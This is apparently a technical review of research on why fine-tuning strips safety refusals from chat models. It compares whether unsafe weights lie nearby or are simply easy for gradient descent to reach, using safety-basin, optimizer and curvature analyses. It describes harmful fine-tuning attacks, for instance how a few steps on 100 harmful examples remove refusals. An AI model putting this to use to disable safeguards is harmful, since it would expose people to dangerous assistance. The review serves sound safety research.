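# Why fine-tuning undoes safety training: nearby unsafe weights or an easy path for gradient descent

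## The two explanations and what each predicts

Chat models gain language and knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of text, and safety training then teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Brief further training can remove those refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six such models on 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The share of harmful test prompts the models refused fell from 91–100% to 0–6%.

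Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, commonly done for ordinary reasons such as teaching it a company's style or tasks. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, but it may still weaken refusals. Both start from an aligned model, one that has been through safety training and no further training since. Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

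Researchers have proposed many reasons why fine-tuning undoes safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists two from earlier work, that some harmless examples push the weights that matter for safety in an unsafe direction, and that aggressive training settings destabilize safe behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) adds others, including that safety training may change only the first words of an answer, or only a sparse set of weights. A more basic question is whether the unsafe model's weights are close to the safe model's, or whether training reaches them easily however far away they are.

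### How training moves the weights

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A full set of weight values is a point in parameter space, which has one axis per weight, and training moves this point. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in a training example. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far they move.

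The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, so steeper slopes produce longer steps. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW, which *MeqMuon* (2026) describes as widely used for pretraining language models, is Adam plus a separate slight shrinking of the weights. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the step across the matrix's directions.

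A narrow valley shows most clearly why this matters. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares three optimizers on a two-dimensional bowl with steep sides and a shallow floor. In 30 steps, plain SGD mostly bounces from side to side, while Adam, at twice the learning rate, travels along the floor and ends with the lowest loss of the three. The sides are steep because the loss has high curvature in that direction. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives it in every direction. High curvature in even one direction forces plain gradient descent to take small steps in all of them, which slows progress in the flat directions. Conditioning, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how severe this slowdown is.

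### Nearby weights or an easy path

According to the proximity explanation, safety is fragile because unsafe weights are close to the safe ones in parameter space. This distance, called the displacement, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. According to the reachability explanation, safety is fragile because gradient descent on data people actually use reaches unsafe weights in few steps.

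If fine-tuning undoes safety training because unsafe weights are nearby, safety training should move the weights far from any unsafe setting. If the cause is an easy path for gradient descent, extra distance helps little, and a defender has to change the slopes and curvature of the loss along that path or remove whatever makes the unsafe behaviour so quick to recover.

Papers often treat four questions as one: whether there are unsafe weights nearby, how many of the nearby weights are unsafe, which direction the unsafe ones are in, and how many training steps it takes to reach them.

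There is good evidence that unsafe weights exist near the aligned ones. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on every move away from the aligned weights. The displacement stayed below 1, whereas benign training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. Even so, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600, while the displacement went from 0.90 to 0.88. So an unsafe model exists well within the distance that benign training covers. But the largely safe model at step 60 was practically as far from the aligned weights, so distance cannot explain the difference between the two.

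In a space with billions of dimensions, unsafe weights can be very close to a model's current weights and still be almost impossible to hit by chance, because they make up so few of the nearby points. Suppose a model with 7.6 billion weights became unsafe after moving one unit in one particular direction. A random move is spread over all the directions, so typically only about 1/87,000 of its length (one over the square root of the number of weights) falls along that one. A random move would have to be tens of thousands of units long to have the same effect. Real models are not this simple, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found a "safety basin" around aligned models, a region in which random weight changes leave refusals intact.

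*AsFT* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B does not simply reverse the path that safety training took. With 10 to 500 training examples, the harmful update was nearly perpendicular to the line from the unaligned weights to the aligned ones. Two unrelated directions in so large a space are also nearly perpendicular, so the finding rules out a simple reversal but leaves many other possibilities open. Lu and colleagues confined each harmful run to a randomly chosen subspace, using a stripped-down form of LoRA, a method that trains small added low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Training recovered the harmful behaviour in every trial. An optimizer can therefore find harmful weights in many different subspaces, though a random point in the same subspace may be safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues instead for a small sensitive subspace,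 a few directions along which small moves change safety behaviour most.

Fine-tuning can undo safety training in very few steps. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Lee and colleagues needed only five examples to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 92–96% to 0–5%. With their batch size and three passes over the data, that took at most six updates.

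### Distance and curvature in the same formula

Optimization theory has formulas for the number of steps, and these can support both explanations. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a matter of making that number large. Their bounds use a smoothness constant L, defined so that the gradient changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. L is therefore an upper bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, at every point. Here d is the distance from the starting weights to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and k is the number of steps.

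Proposition 1 covers plain gradient descent on any L-smooth loss, with the learning rate set to 1/L. To bring the length of the gradient down to ε at some point along the way, the count is

k ≥ (L · d)² / ε²

Proposition 2 covers Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of gradient descent with momentum, on a convex loss, one with a single valley and no other dips. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, the count is

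k ≥ √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

Doubling the distance quadruples the first count and roughly doubles the second. Doubling L also quadruples the first count but raises the second by only about 40%. Rosati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning starts close to its goal and that attempts to increase the distance have failed, so curvature is the quantity left to work with.

The formulas are correct, but the distance in the first one is not part of the standard theorem for gradient descent. In that theorem, each step at learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient length divided by 2L. Adding up k steps, the smallest squared gradient length is at most 2L times the loss gap (the starting loss minus the minimum), divided by k. Rosati and colleagues derive Proposition 1 by replacing the gap with its largest possible value under L-smoothness, (L/2) · d². This replacement is valid, but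 it can only weaken the bound. When the starting loss is near the minimum, the standard theorem gives a small step count however far away the minimum is. In Nesterov's bound, by contrast, the distance is part of the standard result.

More importantly, Proposition 1 gives the number of iterations "needed", but its proof shows only that this many steps are enough. An attacker may need far fewer. For example, if a loss has one weight and constant curvature L = 1, and training starts 10 units from the minimum with ε = 0.1, the formula gives (1 × 10)² / 0.01, or 10,000 steps. Gradient descent with learning rate 1/L reaches the minimum exactly in one step. Nesterov's method is "optimal" in the sense that no method using only gradients has a substantially better rate on the hardest losses in its class, but nobody has shown that the loss in harmful fine-tuning is among the hardest.

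The formulas give the number of steps needed to reach a stationary point of the training loss, but an attacker does not have to train for that long, because refusals can collapse well before convergence. A large L or d in these bounds is therefore a reason to run an experiment, but it does not guarantee a defender any protection.

### How far one AdamW step goes

These formulas were not written for AdamW, which most fine-tuning uses, but the length of an AdamW step is easy to estimate. On the first step, each running average is based on a single gradient. After correcting for starting both averages at zero, Adam divides the gradient by its absolute value, which gives +1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the rule, gives the learning rate as the approximate upper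 limit on how far a weight moves in later steps too.

If N weights each move by the learning rate η, the displacement is η√N. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ gives 0.00002 × 87,000, or about 1.7. Later steps are usually shorter, because gradients from different batches partly cancel in the running average. *AdaMuon* (2025) cites a typical figure of about 0.2 for Adam's change per weight before the learning rate multiplies it, which would make a later step about 0.35 long. A hundred such steps give a total displacement of 35 if they all point the same way and 3.5 if they are all perpendicular to one another.

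A displacement means little without knowing how many weights were free to move. Lu and colleagues' figure of less than 1 comes from a LoRA run, which trains far fewer weights than the full model contains, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7 from full fine-tuning.

The other consequence is that losing refusals within a few steps doesn't show that a short distance to unsafe weights is the cause. Six full-length AdamW steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move a model of about seven billion weights by ten units at most. If refusals are gone by then, unsafe weights lie within ten units, and that is true under either explanation. Finding the cause requires changing the distance while holding the training dynamics fixed, or the reverse.

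### Distance depends on how the network is written down

That is hard to do cleanly because Euclidean distance depends partly on how the network's weights are written down. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* while arguing against a different claim, that networks in flat regions of the loss perform better on new data. When two successive layers are joined by a rectifier, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, one can multiply the first layer's weights by any positive number α and divide the second layer's by α without changing any output. This does change the weights, the gradient and the Hessian, and by choosing α, one can make the largest curvature at a minimum as high as one likes.

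Rescaling a network's weights can change its distance from an unsafe setting without changing the function it computes. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies a positive input by a × b. It is safe at a = 1, b = 1 and becomes unsafe when the product reaches 2. If training changes only b, the unsafe setting is 1 unit away. At a = 10, b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but b only has to rise from 0.1 to 0.2, so the unsafe setting is 0.1 units away. For a squared-error loss, the curvature along b is also 100 times higher. Gradient descent with its learning rate matched to the curvature reaches the unsafe setting in one step in both versions. With a learning rate that suits the first version, it may diverge in the second.

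Most current language models use smoother activation functions than the rectifier, but the same freedom exists wherever one matrix feeds straight into another, as the value and output matrices do inside attention. It also exists in a LoRA adapter, where scaling one factor up and the other down by the same amount leaves their product unchanged. Because of this freedom, Peng and colleagues scale their random directions to the size of each layer's weights so that plots for different models are comparable.

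The proximity explanation can hold despite this objection, because people download and train a model in a single parameterization, where distances between weights are well defined. The objection does rule out comparing raw distances between models with different parameterizations, or treating a distance as a property of the model's behaviour. Reachability also depends on the parameterization, because learning rates do, but that dependence is part of what the reachability explanation claims.

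Closeness of outputs is a separate matter, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and rescaling does not affect it. Qi and colleagues computed it token by token over harmful answers, comparing aligned models with their unaligned base models, and found that the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. When they forced the unaligned Llama-2-7B to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A safe and an unsafe model can therefore differ in behaviour by little more than an opening phrase. That is a good reason to expect fine-tuning to be quick, but it does not show how far the parameters must move, because a small change in outputs may require a large change in parameters, and vice versa.

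### Five tests

The table lists what each explanation predicts for five kinds of experiment. It uses the strong form of the proximity explanation, in which the distance to unsafe weights determines how fragile a model is. The weak form, that unsafe weights exist somewhere nearby, is compatible with nearly any result. One experiment changes curvature without changing the function the model computes, as Rosati and colleagues do with their SpecDef method. Another removes retained circuits, which are mechanisms from pretraining that remain in the model but are no longer used after safety training.

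| Test | Expected if proximity is the cause | Expected if reachability is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random and trained moves of equal length | Both kinds of move damage refusals to a similar degree | Trained moves remove refusals; random moves of the same length mostly do not |
| A changed learning rate or optimizer | The number of steps changes, but refusals fail at about the same displacement | Some settings keep refusals and others lose them, even at similar displacement |
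| The same function with altered curvature | Little change, provided the distance to unsafe weights stays the same | Fine-tuning speeds up, slows down or diverges |
| Weights pushed farther away | Refusals last longer, roughly in line with the added distance | Little gain if the path back is still easy for gradient descent |
| Pretraining circuits removed | Little change unless the removal also increases the distance | Many more steps, because training has to rebuild a mechanism instead of switching it back on |

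## Random weight changes compared with fine-tuning of the same size

Adding random noise to a model's weights is a simple way to estimate what fraction of nearby weight settings are unsafe. If the model still refuses harmful requests after a random change, but not after fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance, the size of the change alone cannot explain the loss of refusals.

### The safety basin

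Peng and colleagues tested four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model, they drew a random direction, scaled it layer by layer as described earlier, and added α times this direction to the weights, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth the size of that layer's weights. At each value of α, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

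The attack success rate stayed close to its original value for some distance on either side of the aligned model, then rose almost vertically. This flat region is the safety basin. All four models had one, though its depth and width differed between models. Llama-2-13B's basin was wider than Llama-2-7B's.

Counting refusal phrases misclassifies gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains none. The edge of the basin is therefore partly the point where the model stops producing coherent text. At α = −0.5 and 0.5, Llama-2-7B-chat produced strings of unrelated words. But at −0.25 it wrote fluently and complied with a harmful request, while at +0.25 it still refused. Random weight changes can thus produce working unsafe models, but in this example only after changing every layer by about a quarter of its size.

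Peng and colleagues turned the plot into a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate) over the sampled values of α

The average leaves out any point where the attack success rate has reached 100%, so VISAGE measures the basin's depth much more than its width. A narrow basin and a wide one get the same score if the model refuses equally often inside both, which makes VISAGE a poor measure of the distance to unsafe weights. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Removing the default prompt, with the weights unchanged, lowered the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74 to 21.

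The test of VISAGE against actual fine-tuning covers only two models. Llama-2-7B-chat, with a VISAGE score of 85.3, went from a 0.2% attack success rate to 85.2% after training on 10 harmful examples. Vicuna-7B, with a score of 73.3, went from 2.5% to 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% for Llama and 96.7% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score held up slightly better, but ranking the models by their attack success rates before fine-tuning would have given the same order. Elsewhere in the paper, the same Vicuna model scores 77.4, a difference of about a third of the gap between the two models' scores.

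When Peng and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. These runs made ten passes over the data, so they processed four times as many examples as the purely harmful runs, which made five. The extra training did not cause more damage, because the damage depended on the direction in which the data pushed the weights.

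Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of the basin. They plot this on a plane through the aligned model, the harmful model and the model trained on mixed data. Since they chose the plane to contain the harmful model, it had to include an unsafe region. The plot doesn't show whether harmful fine-tuning moved the weights farther than a random change can move them while the model stays safe.

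### Random, worst-case and trained directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random weight changes with fine-tuning changes of the same size. They scaled every direction to the length of a random vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, which is about the square root of the number of weights, then multiplied it by a small number α. For Qwen2.5-7B, α = 0.001 moves the weights a distance of about 87 in any direction. At each point they tested the model's safety on AdvBench, along with its general knowledge, maths and coding.

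A harmful fine-tuning run and a random weight change normally differ in both length and direction, so giving them the same length isolates the effect of direction. If the strong form of the proximity explanation were right, all the curves should fall at about the same α.

Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights in random directions left its safety score perfect up to α = 0.001. Its maths and general knowledge scores did not change until α exceeded 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003 and reached zero at α = 0.006, which corresponds to a displacement of about 520.

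Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the worst-case direction, the one in which a weight change of a given size did the most damage. In all three models they tested, every score was already at its lowest at the smallest change they plotted. But this search finds models that have lost their general knowledge and coding ability along with their refusals, and such models are of little use to an attacker.

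Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after fine-tuning, rescaled it and moved along it in a straight line. They did this for three kinds of training:

- **Data similar to the original training data.** They used Qwen's own long-context version of the model as the endpoint. The curves looked like those for random directions, with safety intact inside the basin.
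- **Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.** One pass over this harmless but different data gave a narrower and sharper safe region.
- **Harmful examples from AdvBench.** After only ten training steps, the direction led to a rapid collapse of safety. Maths, coding and general knowledge survived about as well as they did under random noise.

The clearest case is the harmful run, whose direction did no more damage than a random one to three of the four abilities but far more to the fourth. Chen and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Both the harmful training data and the safety test came from AdvBench, so some of the collapse may be specific to requests of that kind.

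The basin's width also depends on direction. *AsFT* reports that it is much wider along the line between the unaligned and aligned weights than along the harmful direction.

### What a straight line can distort

The harmful run moved the weights by 0.071. To plot its direction at the same length as a random move of about 250, Chen and colleagues scaled it up by a factor of roughly 3,500. Nearly all of the curve therefore describes weights that no training run reached. Training recomputes the gradient at every step and can change direction, while the scaled-up line continues in the average direction of the first ten steps. The curve could exaggerate the damage by overshooting, or miss damage that a longer run would have done by changing direction.

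The long-context model has the opposite problem, but milder. It is 152 units from the original, so most of its curve inside the basin interpolates between two real models. Comparing weight changes of equal length is a fair test of direction, but it does not predict what a longer run on the same data would do.

The shape of the edge also depends partly on the scoring. Peng and colleagues found no basin for general capabilities and concluded that the shape was unique to safety. But Chen and colleagues also found basins for maths and coding when they marked whole answers as right or wrong, and a smooth landscape when they scored the probabilities the model assigned to answers. A refusal can become steadily less likely with no visible effect until another opening becomes more likely than the refusal.

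Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and gave it a harmful request, always taking the most probable next token so that any variation came from the weights. The wording differed between noisy copies, but all of them refused. Responses are less stable for requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 on prompts that other researchers had optimized to get past its refusals, and small random weight changes made some of these prompts fail.

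Random weight changes are safer than harmful training, but they can still weaken safety at some sizes and in some models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points out that noise in the weights, hardware faults and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, may each be enough to do so. In Chen and colleagues' plots, Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its basin for general knowledge.

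### The distances of real training runs

Chen and colleagues also measured how far several real changes moved the weights of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike the curves, these distances are not rescaled.

| Change | Displacement | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on harmful examples, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 | Collapses along this direction |
| Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | Safe region narrower than for random moves |
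| Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 | Safe region narrower than for random moves |
| Back to the pretrained base model | 26 | Undoes all training after pretraining |
| To the official long-context version | 152 | Preserved |
| Random noise at α = 0.003 | about 251 | Average score of at least 0.9 |

The order of these distances is almost the reverse of what the strong form of the proximity explanation predicts. The long-context model is about 2,100 times farther away than the harmful one, and it is safe. The base model, which never had safety training, is only 26 units away, about a tenth of the length of a random move that usually leaves refusals intact. So the basin of safe weights extends 251 units in most directions but not toward the base model, which means it cannot be a ball of that radius.

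Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning that stays inside the basin should preserve earlier abilities, and they classify the common fine-tuning runs as inside it. By the same measure, the harmful run is also inside, deeper than any other run. Staying within the basin's radius therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and "leaving the basin" has to mean crossing its edge in a particular direction rather than moving more than a particular distance.

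Chen and colleagues list the distance of 0.071 without a safety score for that exact endpoint, so it shows how far a harmful run moved the weights, not the exact distance at which refusals failed. It is also surprisingly small, since one full-length AdamW step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would cover about 0.087, more than all ten steps of the run covered together. A gradual warm-up of the learning rate, or updates lost to rounding, could explain this. Even if the true distance to an unsafe model were a hundred times larger, it would still be far below 251.

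### A guarantee that ends before the first step

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much damage any fine-tuning can do, including harmful fine-tuning. They use randomized smoothing, a method from research on image classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the model's weights and averages the score over many independent draws of the noise. The model's weights are then the centre of a distribution of models, and fine-tuning moves that centre.

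If the centre moves only slightly, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and contain nearly the same models. As each model's score lies between 0 and 1, the average can change only as much as the part that does not overlap allows. For a displacement Δ, this gives

loss of average score ≤ Δ / (√(2π) · σ)

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with σ = 0.003 is added to its weights. An appendix gives σ = 0.03 for the same result, but 0.003 fits the raw scores, where coding has collapsed by σ = 0.006. With 7.6 billion weights, a typical draw of this noise has a length of 0.003 × √(7.6 billion), or about 260. The paper's figure of 251 corresponds to exactly 7 billion weights.

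With σ = 0.003, the bound allows the average score to fall by at most Δ / 0.0075. A displacement of 0.001 can therefore lower it by at most 0.13, from 0.9 to 0.77. At a displacement of about 0.0068, the guaranteed score reaches zero, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The harmful run moved the weights ten times that distance. A single AdamW step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move them about 1.7, which is 250 times 0.0068.

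A sharper version of the theorem uses the starting score as well:

new average score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Δ/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a displacement of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. At a displacement of 0.071, it is effectively zero.

The model can withstand random moves of length 260, but the guarantee only covers moves up to 0.007. These numbers are consistent because noise of length 260 typically moves the weights by only σ, or 0.003, along any one direction chosen in advance. A harmful run that moves the weights by 0.071 goes about 24 times farther in its own direction than the noise normally does. At that distance, the cloud of noisy models around the original weights and the cloud around the fine-tuned weights have almost no overlap, even though each has a radius of about 260.

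The size of the weight change that the guarantee covers grows in proportion to σ. To guarantee a score of even 0.5 after the harmful run, Qwen2.5-7B would have to keep its 0.9 average at σ = 0.055, nine times the noise level at which its coding score reached zero. Covering one AdamW step of length 1.7 would require a σ of about 1.3. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can run them without adding noise, and the theorem sets no limit on how unsafe that model is.

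### Near but rare

The results support the weak form of the proximity explanation and contradict the strong form. Unsafe weights are close to the aligned ones, probably much closer than the distance ordinary fine-tuning covers. But they make up very little of the space at that distance, so a random change almost never reaches them. Training on harmful examples does reach them, because the gradient points along the few directions that make compliance more likely.

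Random sampling was very unlikely to find this particular direction. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples for their statistical tests. Even if all 100,000 random moves had been safe, that would only show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 20,000 moves are unsafe. The chance that a random move follows one particular direction is far smaller than 1 in 20,000.

A defender of the proximity explanation can fairly reply that it concerns the distance to the nearest unsafe weights, and that random changes do not follow the shortest path to them. Comparing random and trained changes shows that direction matters, but not whether refusals would last longer if the nearest unsafe weights were farther away. The comparison does rule out using basin width as a measure of that distance. Both papers found wider basins in larger models, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are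 more robust to fine-tuning. However, they base this conclusion on the smoothing theorem, which stops applying at weight changes far smaller than those at which fine-tuning does any damage.

### How densely useful weights surround a model

Unsafe weights might be more common than the basin suggests if pretrained models are generally surrounded by weights with different skills. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found evidence of this for ordinary tasks. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to Qwen2.5 chat models and counted how many noisy copies did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. They also selected the best 50 of 5,000 noisy copies and combined their answers by vote, which gave results comparable to standard training methods.

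Some of these gains came only from better formatting. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, Gan and Isola traced 19 percentage points of GSM8K accuracy to problems that the original had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12 points to problems that it had got wrong. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then showed that the voting results do not require special weights nearby. They left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the scores from which the model picks each token. With the same selection and voting, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of competition maths problems, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7%. Much of the benefit comes from having varied answers to choose among. The count of noisy copies that match or beat the original still stands, but the case that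 each one is an expert is weaker.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) come closer to the question about refusals in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, because they compare random search with training on the same behaviours. They trained 18 models to produce nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format, by adding one constant vector to each layer's activations. They measured how far they could scale or rotate those vectors before losing half of the gain. Separately, they tried 300 random weight changes at each of several sizes and checked whether the best ones improved the behaviour on new prompts.

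Random search succeeded in 17% of cases where the behaviour tolerated the most scaling and rotation, and in none where it tolerated the least. It failed in every model for the three most sensitive behaviours. Training worked well on average, but random search found none of the nine behaviours in ten of the 18 models, so a behaviour can be easy to train and still be practically impossible to find by chance.

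None of these three papers measured refusals, so they give no direct estimate of how many nearby weights are unsafe. They do show that the number of nearby weights that change a behaviour varies greatly with the behaviour. The best evidence on refusals of plainly harmful requests comes from the basin experiments, which suggest that unsafe weights are rare until the noise is large enough to damage the model in other ways.

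### Training a model to withstand noise

If a wide basin protects a model, widening it should help. Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during pretraining by adding fresh noise to the weights before computing each gradient, then applying the update to the noise-free weights. They used a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2, about a sixtieth the size of Qwen2.5-7B, and set σ to 0.01.

The method reduced forgetting. After 300,000 steps of pretraining, the noise-trained model had a loss of 2.97 on its pretraining text, compared with 2.94 for a model trained normally. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the noise-trained model's loss by 0.40, to 3.37, and the normally trained model's loss by 0.55, to 3.49. The noise-trained model learned the new data almost as fast as the other model.

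Even with harmless data, fine-tuning can move a model's weights in a direction that does far more damage than a random one. In a shorter set of runs, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the normally trained model on C4, a collection of ordinary web text. This moved the weights a distance of about 1.1 and raised the loss on the pretraining text from 3.05 to 4.90. Random noise a hundred times larger raised it only to 3.13. For changes of equal size, these figures contradict the paper's proposal that damage from random noise is an upper bound on damage from benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning aims to improve the model and noise does not.

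Resistance to noise also did not reliably predict forgetting. One comparison model, trained with a mild form of dropout that adds noise to activations, withstood random weight noise better than the normally trained model but forgot more at every distance when fine-tuned on C4.

The improvement from noise training does not settle whether distance or curvature is responsible. For small σ, the loss that the method minimizes is approximately

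average noisy loss ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss at weights θ, and tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes. Training against noise therefore reduces total curvature as it widens the basin. An advocate of proximity can say that the edge has moved farther away, and an advocate of reachability can say that training now meets gentler slopes. The experiment changes both.

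The result is even harder to apply to safety. The GPT-2 model had no refusals to lose, and Chen and colleagues measured how well it remembered its pretraining text. Forgetting old text and learning new instructions are separate, so a method can slow one without slowing the other. In harmful fine-tuning, a model learns to comply with harmful requests and forgets its refusals, so a model that learns new skills at the normal speed may also lose its refusals at the normal speed.

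## Harmless training data that bends towards safety-critical weights

Harmful examples reward a model for complying with harmful requests, so their gradient points towards compliance from the first step. Maths problems and conversation summaries don't, yet training on them can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A model trained to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar fine-tuning.

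This is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions in parameter space, because an update unrelated to safety should barely move the weights along them. As in the earlier calculation for a single direction, a random update has almost none of its length along so few directions.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues propose that training on harmless data starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bends into them because the fine-tuning loss is curved. This is a form of the reachability explanation, since the damage comes from the route gradient descent takes.

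### Which directions matter

Springer and colleagues define damage as the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal, safe responses. For a small weight change Δθ, it is approximately

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. It is computed by multiplying the gradient of a response's log-probability by its own transpose and averaging over many responses drawn from the model. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the damage along its eigenvector. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ does about ½λs² of damage. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

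The formula has no term proportional to distance because Springer and colleagues assume that safety training has reached its optimum, where the slope is zero. Real safety training stops before reaching it, so some damage could at first grow in direct proportion to the distance moved.

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same formula to describe the region of tolerable weight changes, an ellipsoid that is narrow along sensitive directions and long along the others. If the tolerable damage is 0.02, the ellipsoid extends 0.02 units along a direction with eigenvalue 100, and 20 units along one with eigenvalue 0.0001. This shape would explain why Qwen2.5-7B can withstand a random move of about 250 units but lose its refusals after a tiny harmful one.

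Pruning experiments also suggest that safety depends on particular weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's safety collapsed after pruning a specific 3% of its weights, which means setting them to zero. Pruning a random 3% had a negligible effect. Springer and colleagues cite this as evidence against the random-move calculation, but that calculation also predicts that random pruning would do little harm. The experiment doesn't show that training on harmless data would find the weights that matter. Nor does it show that safety depends on only a few directions, since 3% of a model with seven billion weights is 210 million weights.

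Springer and colleagues looked for the sensitive subspace directly. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses and used a random projection to compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. In the matrices built from these compressed gradients, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration would appear with any data.

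*When Safety Routing Breaks* has a better test because it compares refusals with answers to science questions, using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers. In one of the last layers, the figures were 72% and 22%. Safety seems more concentrated, but part of the difference may come from wording, since refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar texts have similar gradients.

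### Three conditions and a fourth power

Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights, and H is the Hessian of that loss, which measures how the gradient changes direction as training proceeds. F measures how sharply safety depends on the weights.

1. Almost all the curvature in F lies in d directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
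2. The gradient g starts out almost perpendicular to those directions. Its component in the sensitive subspace has length ε at most.
3. The gradient then turns towards them. The component of Hg in the sensitive subspace, weighted by the square root of F, has length γ or more.

The derivation treats training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. Moving at that velocity changes the gradient at a rate of −Hg, so the velocity changes at a rate of +Hg. After a short time t,

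weight change ≈ −t g + (t²/2) Hg

The first term almost misses the sensitive subspace, by condition 2. The second term enters it, by condition 3, and grows with the square of time. Since damage grows with the square of the distance moved inside the subspace, it grows with the fourth power of time:

damage ≈ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

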